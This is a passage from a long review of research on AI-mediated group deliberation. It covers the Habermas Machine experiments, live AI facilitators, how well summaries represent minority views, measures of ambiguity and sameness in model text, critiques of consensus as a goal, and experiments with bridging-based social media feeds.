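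Groups moved towards the majority view more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. When asked directly, participants said in 30% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% that it had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Presumably, some found that the statement put their existing view better than they had.

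### What caused the convergence?

Participants learned from the statements what others in their group thought, and that information alone might have changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. The agreement index did not rise in these groups (the estimated change was a drop of half a point), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

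This is good evidence that reading a list of opinions does not bring people together the way AI mediation did. But the researchers recruited these groups separately, and because their task had no critique round, they also thought and wrote less about the issue. More importantly, they did not talk to one another, so the comparison does not show whether AI mediation works better than an ordinary conversation.

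People who talk to each other seem to converge without help from AI. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 people in the United States discussed a policy by text chat in groups of three. Some groups had prepared with an AI chatbot, some had prepared by writing alone, and some had watched an unrelated video. In the video groups, the gap between the two most extreme opinions narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale during the discussion. This suggests that merely reading other people's opinions, the baseline in the UK experiments, was easy to beat, although those experiments used a different measure and different questions in a different country.

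The human mediators' results also raise doubts about how much of the convergence was due to the AI. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which the group preferred the human mediator's statement, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. They suggest that the caucus method itself may cause the convergence, rather than any special quality of the AI. But in these rounds the human mediator had written an unusually successful statement, and participants had also seen the machine's version, so the analysis can't separate the influence of the two statements. If they are right about the method, the case for using AI depends mainly on its speed and cost.

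The researchers found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the initial views of the rest of their group. They take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to change their views. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already inclined to move will probably like the statement more.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants in these experiments had signed up through an online platform that pays people to take part in research. To test the system on a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed three questions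 each time in small groups, using the same procedure as before.

Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier volunteers had, and the agreement index rose again. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction. They found some evidence that it did on five of the questions.

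| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could easily have been due to chance.

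The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three positions. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions. Even if nothing had changed, nine independent tests would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual threshold for significance. The results for prisons and asylum passed a much stricter threshold.

The asylum result matters most for a government that might use such a tool. Support rose from a minority to a bare majority after a short discussion, so a minister would have received a different answer after the discussion than before it. Whether the second answer was better depends on why people changed their minds. The study had no comparison group of 200 people who answered the questions twice without AI mediation. The researchers did check whether the AI's statements had favoured the positions that gained support,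 and found no evidence that this explained the shifts.

The event also lacked much of what a citizens' assembly normally includes. Participants heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage, so anyone with a mistaken idea of how many people seek asylum in the UK probably still had it at the end. No authority had promised to respond to the results, and participants knew that nothing would follow from them, which may have made it easier to compromise. The second survey came immediately after the discussions, so it could not show whether the shifts lasted.

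### Common ground or acceptable wording?

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiments can't distinguish between two explanations of the machine's success. Participants may have thought about the opposing views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the model may have found wording that everyone could tolerate, which would give only the appearance of common ground. The system works by predicting which wording people will rank highly, so it could succeed even if the participants didn't reason at all.

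The change in people's positions partly answers this. Participants reported their positions on a separate scale that did not refer to the group statement, so clever wording of the statement could not by itself have produced the eight-point rise. But they may have changed their positions because they found a reason persuasive, or because they had just learned what the group wanted and went along with it. *The Deliberative Deficit* recommends measuring whether people integrate one another's perspectives as well as whether they end up on the same side, but does not claim that the result is wrong.

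Tessler and colleagues accept that endorsement need not mean agreement. For example, a resident who wants the high street left open may endorse a statement that most of the group favours closing it but some fear for the shops, because it describes the group's views fairly. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". It could be useful to a council, but it differs from a compromise that both sides want, and the ratings do not distinguish between the two.

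### AI facilitators in live discussions

Newer language models respond fast enough to take part in a live conversation, and most of the trials since 2025 have tested them in this role. The AI usually facilitates the people's discussion by summarizing, asking questions and drawing in quiet members. These trials therefore do not show whether the 2024 findings would hold with a newer model.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 people in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute discussions, under different conditions, about how to divide money among three charities. The money was real ($7,200 in total), and groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where it went. The first experiment compared three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 225 groups, compared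 having no facilitator with two styles of facilitation by Gemini. In one style, Gemini mainly summarized the discussion, and in the other it looked for problems such as agreement without reasons and responded with questions.

Neither style significantly increased agreement. Groups already agreed closely after talking, with a median score of 91 out of 100 in the first round, so there was little room for improvement. The task also rewarded agreement and concerned charities that few people would strongly object to, so the result is a poor guide to a dispute over asylum policy.

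The facilitators did, however, change how groups divided the money. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but both differences were too large to attribute easily to chance. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the facilitators influenced groups by repeating some of the members' proposals. If one person suggests giving a charity almost nothing and the AI includes that figure in a summary, the others may start to treat it as a reasonable starting point. A facilitator could affect the outcome this way without favouring any charity, and a measure of overall agreement would not show the effect.

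Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts show that messages were spread about as evenly among members without one. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, and 2.39 and 2.14 with the two facilitator styles. People also sent slightly fewer messages when the AI was present. They may have valued having their points acknowledged, which is a benefit, but an organization that judged the tool by its users' satisfaction would overestimate its effect on equal participation.

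### Preparing people to talk

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a third of the groups used AI, and only before the group discussion. Participants in these groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how someone on the other side might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not to supply arguments. Another third of the groups answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched the video. Everyone then discussed one of three US policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

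The researchers scored the discussions on a standard quality index, which includes measures such as whether people justify their claims and respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups. This means about 62% of them scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no difference. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did.

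The same language model acted as the chatbot and scored the messages, so it may have given higher scores to habits of expression that the chatbot had encouraged. A second model and human checks on 108 messages gave similar scores, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

Over the whole session, opinions moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. The AI mainly changed the timing. Before the discussion began, 30% of those who used the chatbot had shifted their position, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups and 0.37 in the video groups. The paper reports that both falls were significant, but this does not show that one was larger than the other. Most of the advantage in empathy and understanding had disappeared by the end, because people who only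 talked to one another caught up.

Other researchers have continued the approach of Argyle and colleagues, in which AI suggests wording for people's messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people in the United States had four three-minute group chats. After each chat, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. The paper reports that AI suggestions can make people less likely to sort themselves into groups that share their opinions. This may matter more than agreement in any single conversation, since people who leave a group after the first argument cannot help it reach a shared statement.

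### Statements for experts

The closest recent parallel to the Habermas Machine's revision stage comes from medicine. In the Delphi method, experts rate statements anonymously, organizers revise the statements that lack enough support, and the experts rate them again. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 50 international clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% agreed. Human reviewers revised the failed statements for one panel. For the other, an AI system drafted the revisions from the experts' comments and the scientific literature, and two researchers checked them.

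Of the 28 statements, 20 passed before revision and 26 after it in the human-revised panel, compared with 13 and 24 in the AI-assisted panel. Because the panels started at different levels, it is fairer to compare the net gains as a share of the statements that had initially failed. These were six out of eight with human revision (75%) and 11 out of 15 with AI (73%). The rates are nearly equal, but the numbers are very small, and the researchers did no significance tests. They also did not record how much time the AI saved, although saving time was the main reason to use it.

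Some work has gone beyond small groups and online volunteers, but without a comparison group. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used language models and bridging-based ranking with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the resulting joint statements. That is striking agreement at such a time, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, and nobody knows what they would have achieved with human facilitators alone.

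### Problems with a correct answer

Psychologists use a standard test called the hidden profile task to see whether a group makes good use of what its members know. Researchers divide the relevant facts among the members so that each person's facts point to the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining everyone's facts. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

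In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 281 groups of five people in the United States. Each group had to choose which of three fictional cities should host an international sporting event. With one point added for each advantage and one subtracted for each drawback, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw a selection of the facts that made Myloria look best. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

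The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly because the least active members participated more. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly improved the choice of city. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that the extra information, though substantial, was not enough to overcome the members' misleading initial impressions.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a better result. It asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was, by definition, the one with the most qualities rated "exceptional". After each new message, GPT-5 rated out of 100 how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it stepped in only if one of these scored more than 70. In some groups it wrote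 to everyone, and in others to each member privately. It was not told which candidate was best.

Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With the AI, 26 of 46 did (56.5%) when its messages were public, and the same number did when they were private. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for each version runs from a 15% to a sixfold increase in the odds of success.

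The two experiments differed in many ways that might explain the contrast. The second used a newer model and smaller groups, and its facilitator chose when to speak and argued against hasty agreement. It also counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so its success rate depends on both accuracy and unanimity. The AI more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Suppose that 40% of groups without AI are unanimous and 80% of those are right, so the success rate is 32%. If the AI raises unanimity to 70% and unanimous groups are still right 80% of the time, the success rate rises to 56%, even though a unanimous vote is no more likely to be right than before.

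Some evidence suggests that information also played a part. Groups that received public messages from the AI mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. With private messages the figure was 1.9, not significantly higher than without help, yet these groups chose correctly just as often. They did spend less time repeating facts that everyone knew. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often groups with and without the AI agreed unanimously on the wrong candidate.

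## Measurements of the texts: minority views, vagueness and sameness

Critics suspect that AI mediators leave out minorities, win approval with vague wording and make people's opinions more alike. Researchers can at least partly measure whether each of these happens. A group's vote for a statement does not show whose views the statement left out or whether everyone who voted for it understood it the same way, but researchers can check both by comparing the statement with the opinions that went into it.

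### The weight of minority opinions

In about 77% of the discussions in the main Habermas Machine experiments, the group's members started on different sides of the issue. To measure how far the group statements reflected the minority's views, Tessler and colleagues used a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers (768 here) so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they found the direction in this space of numbers that led from disagreement to agreement, and scored every opinion and group statement along it.

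The scores correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants reported in the survey, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They therefore reflect people's positions reasonably well on average but can be badly wrong for any one person. Almost all the group statements (96%) scored between the most opposed and the most favourable opinion in the group, as expected of a compromise.

The researchers then treated each statement's score as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's scores, and estimated the weights. On average, 29% of a group belonged to the minority, and the minority's weight in the initial statements was also 0.29. After the critiques it rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions on closing the high street averaged 10 on this scale and the minority's averaged 0, this change would move the statement's score from 7.1 to 6.4. Tessler and colleagues think that the initial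 statement appeals mainly to the majority, that the minority then objects, and that the revision reflects those objections.

This is good evidence that the machine did not simply write down the majority's view. But the weights are averages, so the statement could have ignored the minority in some groups and conceded too much to it in others. The scale also measures only how far a text is for or against a position, so a statement about the high street could have exactly the right score and still omit the resident's point about her son's asthma. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because a good statement may contain a new idea that isn't a mixture of the original opinions.

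Although the statements gave minorities at least their proportional share, people's opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. This could be because participants mostly saw statements that leaned towards the majority. To test this, Tessler and colleagues calculated the fraction of each group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups with a higher fraction did not move significantly further towards the majority. The researchers conclude that the content of the statements, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view, changed people's minds.

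The test does not rule out simple conformity, though, because even a balanced statement may mention that most of the group wants the street closed.

### Summaries of large consultations

A summary of five short opinions can include them all, but a public consultation may bring in thousands, and any readable summary of those has to omit most of the detail. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured whose opinions 18 language models tend to omit. The researchers asked 300 people in the United States for a written opinion on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and rated how well a model's summary represented them. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents any given opinion.

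To study minority views more closely, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked everyone whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were worse at representing those who said yes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI, equivalent to about 0.6 and 0.16 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale.

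People may be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used a statistical method to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that linked tariffs to public discussion of race. For most models, these opinions scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. Almost none of the people whom the statistical method identified considered themselves a minority.

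The model that scored the summaries is a weak point, because its scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.48. It may also give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, because its training data included few like them, and the comparison with random opinions would not reveal this fault. The study included no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether people would have represented minority views any better.

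Some omissions from a summary matter more than others. Among the unusual opinions was one from a respondent who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, which a minister doesn't need to know. But many people who thought their view of tariffs was unusual were unsure whether tariffs would help. If a summary plays down this doubt, the minister may think the public is more decided than it is.

A good summary should also not depend on which opinions the model reads first. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the same research as evidence that summaries do depend on this. The original paper lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but reports no meaningful effect in the results section.

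### Does vague wording win support?

A system designed to win endorsement might write statements too vague to object to. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, includes a scoring guide under which a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. Tessler and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in small groups, but they acknowledge in their 2026 essay that maximizing endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

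Vagueness can cause trouble once somebody has to act on a decision. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point. The question's wording left it unclear what a Yes vote would have authorized. Vagueness can also be useful, since it lets officials apply a rule to circumstances nobody foresaw, and it may help people agree on a goal while leaving the details for later.

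To find out whether it really does help people agree, Dong and colleagues developed a measure called DELTA. It defines a text as ambiguous if people disagree about how it applies to concrete cases, even if the wording sounds clear. Each rater answers two questions about a policy and a case: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater who answers yes and then no gets a value of 1, and one who answers no and then yes gets 0. A rater who answers no to both, because the policy does not settle the matter, gets 0.5. If x is the average value across all raters, the policy's ambiguity in that case is:

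4x(1 − x)

The result is 0 if everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 if the raters are evenly split. The DELTA score is the average over all cases.

Suppose the town adopts the statement "The high street should put people before cars", and raters are asked whether it lets a disabled resident drive to the pharmacy on a Sunday. If five of ten raters think it permits the journey and five think it prohibits it, x is 0.5 and the score is 1. The council could instead write "No private cars at weekends, except for drivers with a disabled parking permit". The score is then 0 if all ten raters think the ​statement permits the journey, and 0.64 if two of them think it prohibits it.

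The score is also 1 if all ten raters answer no to both questions. Dong and colleagues count this as ambiguity because the text does not determine what should happen. A precise statement can therefore score badly on cases it was never meant to cover, so the scores are useful only for comparing texts that the same raters judge on the same cases.

Asking people to make so many judgments is expensive, so the researchers mostly used language models to write the cases and simulate the raters, giving them roles such as a university administrator or a student activist. They checked the simulated raters against real ones for 20 policies on free speech at universities. Thirty Americans, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy in 20 cases adapted from real campus disputes. The human and simulated rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48.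 This agreement is only moderate and covers a single topic, but asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

In a second check, the researchers constructed ten policies that would divide the simulated raters and ten that would not. DELTA separated the two sets perfectly, while direct ratings by a language model ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order. But the researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings.

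Dong and colleagues then applied DELTA to statements from four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Polis had sorted the participants in each discussion into two groups, and they measured a statement's broad appeal by its approval rate in whichever group liked it less. The more ambiguous statements did not have significantly broader appeal in any of the four discussions, although they should have if vagueness helps people to agree.

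People wrote those statements, so the results for the Habermas Machine's statements are more relevant. The researchers ranked about 70 statements on each of eight topics by ambiguity, using only statements from groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or agreed slightly. The share who disagreed changed little. Vaguer wording seems to have made supporters somewhat less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

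This counts against the idea that people endorsed the machine's statements highly because they were vague, but the evidence is preliminary. The researchers did not check the simulated raters against human raters for either the Polis or the Habermas Machine statements. They also did not adjust for other differences between statements, such as length. Participants saw only statements that had already won a simulated election, so they may never have seen the vaguest candidates. One of the four researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped develop the Habermas Machine.

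### Similar opinions and similar wording

The worry that AI will make everyone think alike covers three effects. Members of one group may move closer together, as they did after AI mediation, which many people would call a success. Separate groups may also move in the same direction, as they did on some questions in the virtual citizens' assembly. This is harder to interpret, because the groups may all have found the same arguments convincing, or the same model may have influenced them all in the same way. The biases of a hundred human mediators differ and partly cancel out, but a single model's biases would not if every group in a country used it. Finally, a model may use the same phrases and ideas for every group, whether or not anyone's opinion changes.

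Most of the recent evidence concerns what language models write outside deliberation. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests adapted from real conversations with chatbots, and reports detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. The researchers used a text encoder to measure how similar the answers were, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

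Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so their similarity can exceed 0.8 even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains much of the similarity, but not all of it. Neither team collected answers from people, who may repeat one another just as much.

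Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but there were also 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so the designers of a mediation system could reduce sameness without retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence has not established homogenization, not that it is unreal.

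These findings carry over only partly to mediated deliberation. A request for a metaphor gives the model almost no information, whereas an AI mediator receives several people's opinions, and the position scores show that its statements depend on them. The mediator could still use the same framing for every group, for example by presenting every dispute as a balance between freedom and safety. Tessler and colleagues did not report how similar the wording was across groups. Their data are public, and every group in the virtual assembly discussed the same nine questions, so other researchers could measure this similarity. They would also need statements by human mediators on the same questions to know how much similarity is normal.

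*DOCKET* (2026) comes closer to public decision-making. It compares comments sent to US agencies about proposed regulations with comments written by language models. Among the human commenters, companies wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, so no single group raised the full range of concerns. Procedure accounted for 60% of the claims in the models' comments, compared with 16% in the human ones. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. The models wrote in place of the public, so an AI mediator that starts from people's own words may do better. But it is still worth checking how much personal experience survives in group statements, since none of the measures above would detect its loss.

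Selecting a single winner can narrow the results further. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) examines a method in which a model writes several answers, a program groups them by meaning, and the user receives one from the largest group. Where reasonable people differ, this method systematically discards minority answers, and the user never learns that there were others to choose from. In the paper's tests, the answers were already so alike that the selection changed little. The Habermas Machine avoids this particular fault because extra copies of a statement do not affect its simulated election.

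Jiang and colleagues found that models' scores for texts matched human ratings less closely when people's tastes differed. This should be less of a problem for the Habermas Machine, whose reward model predicts each participant's preferences separately, but a council that simply asked a chatbot to choose the best statement would not have that safeguard.

### Should agreement be the goal?

Some critics think deliberation should not aim at consensus, so even a mediator that represented everyone fairly, in clear and varied language, would not satisfy them. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks an automatic generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of agreement and moral inclusivity. As Zaghouani (2026) summarizes the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas saw an orientation towards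 consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, and did not want people to organize deliberation around reaching consensus.

Palomo Hernández (2025) explains in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that, in Habermas's theory, deliberation requires people to be open to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it. People who only want to impose their position are acting strategically, not deliberating. Deliberation can still end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. The Habermas Machine always ends with a group statement, so a group cannot finish by reporting that it could not agree. Palomo Hernández also fears that people will treat the statement as the result of a completed debate, whereas a democratic decision should always remain open to challenge.

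Scholars disagree about whether Habermas made consensus the aim of communication, but the objection does not depend on his authority. Suppose most residents endorse closing the high street at weekends, and the two opponents go along with it even though they need the road to reach a dialysis clinic. The council might make a better decision with a blunt account of the conflict than with a compromise everyone could tolerate.

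Some of the criticism fits the 2022 model better than its successor, the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian because the earlier system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but the Habermas Machine uses rankings. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built a system to move people towards agreement and then treated convergence as proof that it had worked. In fact, the designers trained it only to write statements that people would endorse, and measured changes of opinion separately. But they did present reduced division as a benefit, and these critics reject that assumption.

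Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that much of the benefit of deliberation comes from friction between people, which helps them understand one another's values. The 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. Without that evidence, he writes, it is hard to tell whether the machine fosters democratic engagement or only an illusion of consensus. Oleart and Palomo (2025) object more broadly, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, that efforts to improve citizens' assemblies with technology distract from the question of whether such small assemblies are desirable at all. They would rather see democracy built on mass politics and collective organizations.

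The designers' main reply is that common ground need not mean consensus. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". For the high street, it might record that everyone wants safer crossings but that the group is split three to two on closing the road. Such a statement would narrow the dispute and could provide the agenda for a vote or negotiation. Tessler and colleagues also regard the statements as proposals that people can reject, not binding policies.

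The reply shows that an AI mediator can record disagreement, but not that it will whenever it should. The Habermas Machine chooses statements by election, so a frank account of a dispute will win only if participants prefer it to a pleasant compromise.

### Systems that report disagreement

One remedy is to change what the system rewards. Zaghouani proposes that every candidate statement include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts the group has not resolved. The system would still favour statements that people endorse, but it would also reward them for covering all the main viewpoints and representing minority ones, and penalize "erasure", the omission of important objections. For example, if two of the five residents had marked access to the clinic as important, a statement that didn't mention it would lose points even if all five would endorse it.

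Someone would have to decide how much weight to give each of these aims, and Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits before the deliberation begins. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats a failure to agree as a result in its own right. In its system, language-model agents play the people a policy would affect, each with a demographic profile and a set of values. An agent that objects to a proposal must quote the argument it is attacking, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. A proposal survives only if the debate resolves the arguments against it. If the agents do not converge, the system reports the competing positions with the reasons for each, and assesses their likely effects by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

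A council that used KITA AI could therefore learn why people might disagree about the high street without having to accept a compromise. But no residents would have taken part. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the results as consultation with the population, because the agents carry the biases of the underlying models. They also note that the later stages cannot recover an important perspective left out of the initial list of agents. The system can rerun past policy debates to check its accuracy, but the paper gives no results from such checks.

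Simulated groups may also agree too easily, according to *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026). *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) treats such convergence as a failure in policy simulations, which are meant to show where different perspectives lead. It tests whether running a panel on seven different small models preserves more of the disagreement. Earlier research had found that mixing models did not reduce convergence on questions with a correct answer.

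AI-generated perspectives may be more useful as an addition to a human discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the conversation live and simulated what absent stakeholders might say. Participants and facilitators reported that it started new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered. They also found some of its contributions too general and worried that people might come to rely on AI to imagine others' views.

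## Field experiments: social media feeds that favour bridging content

Few people will join a mediated discussion, but billions use social media, where ranking algorithms determine which political posts they see. If the algorithms favoured posts that appeal to both sides, people might become less hostile to their opponents without having to deliberate. An experiment with five alternative feeds found a very small reduction in hostility, but it is less clear that posts with cross-party appeal caused it.

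### The case against ranking by engagement

The large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. Critics argue that this rewards divisive posts, because insulting the other side can win a lot of approval from one's own. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) proposes bridging-based ranking as a remedy, which favours posts that appeal to both sides. Suppose a post calling the high street plan a war on motorists gets 100 likes, all from opponents of the plan, while a post about safer crossings gets 60, half from each side. Ranking by total likes puts the motorists post on top. Ranking each post by likes from its less enthusiastic side puts the crossings post on top, by 30 to zero.

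There is good evidence that ranking posts by engagement can increase outrage in feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers built the feeds and randomly assigned people to them. An engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a feed that put the newest posts first.

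Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* that US users of X engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with very hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A feed that ranks posts by engagement may therefore contain more hostility mainly because it contains more politics.

There was less evidence for bridging when Ovadya and Thorburn proposed it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those engaging people of similar politics. This correlation among comments did not show how promoting them would affect readers. In a 2023 article for Nieman Lab, Thorburn and Ovadya acknowledged that many questions were open.

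### Five alternative feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment to compare several alternative rankings on several platforms at once. Three of the rankings came from a competition with expert judges. The research team chose the other two, which use classifiers made by Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the project.

The 9,386 participants, all in the United States, installed a desktop browser extension. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. When a participant opened a feed on Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the text of up to about 50 posts to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay. The experiment ran from September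 2024 to February 2025, with surveys at sign-up, in the week before the November election and in the week before the January inauguration.

The Uprank Bridging ranker only reordered posts and comments. A language model trained on people's ratings of 11,973 online comments scored each item for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The ranker then sorted items by their average score. The researchers had also planned to score nuance, but dropped it after finding that the classifier mostly detected long comments.

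Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic started from the same average, then subtracted half of a score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half of a score for toxicity, such as insults and threats. For example, a moving personal story that ends in abuse might average 0.6 on the good qualities and score 0.5 on both divisive rhetoric and toxicity, for a total of 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1. A plainer post with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 would total 0.3. The combined ranker would therefore put the plainer post first, whereas Uprank Bridging would put the abusive story first.

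Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that rating organizations considered reliable. It gave half of the selection weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It matched the posts to topics already in a person's feed and limited them to 15% of what that person saw each day.

The Challenging Stereotypes ranker replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a participant's feed with posts that GPT-4o had classified as ideologically surprising. Examples in the model's instructions included Texas producing more solar energy than California and a well-known liberal doubting the benefits of immigration. The ranker also used posts that the participant would probably disagree with, from sources they usually agreed with.

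Diverse Approval, which Thorburn helped to design, was the closest to the bridging proposal. It replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that both parties might like. GPT-4o-mini rated each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find it. A post needed at least 3 on both ratings, and the lower of the two was its bridging score. Unlike Community Notes, which relies on ratings from real people, Diverse Approval used only the model's estimates, which the researchers did not systematically check.

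### Effects on polarization and use

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Stray and colleagues measured it with an index of four questions about warmth towards each party's voters and comfort with having friends from each party.

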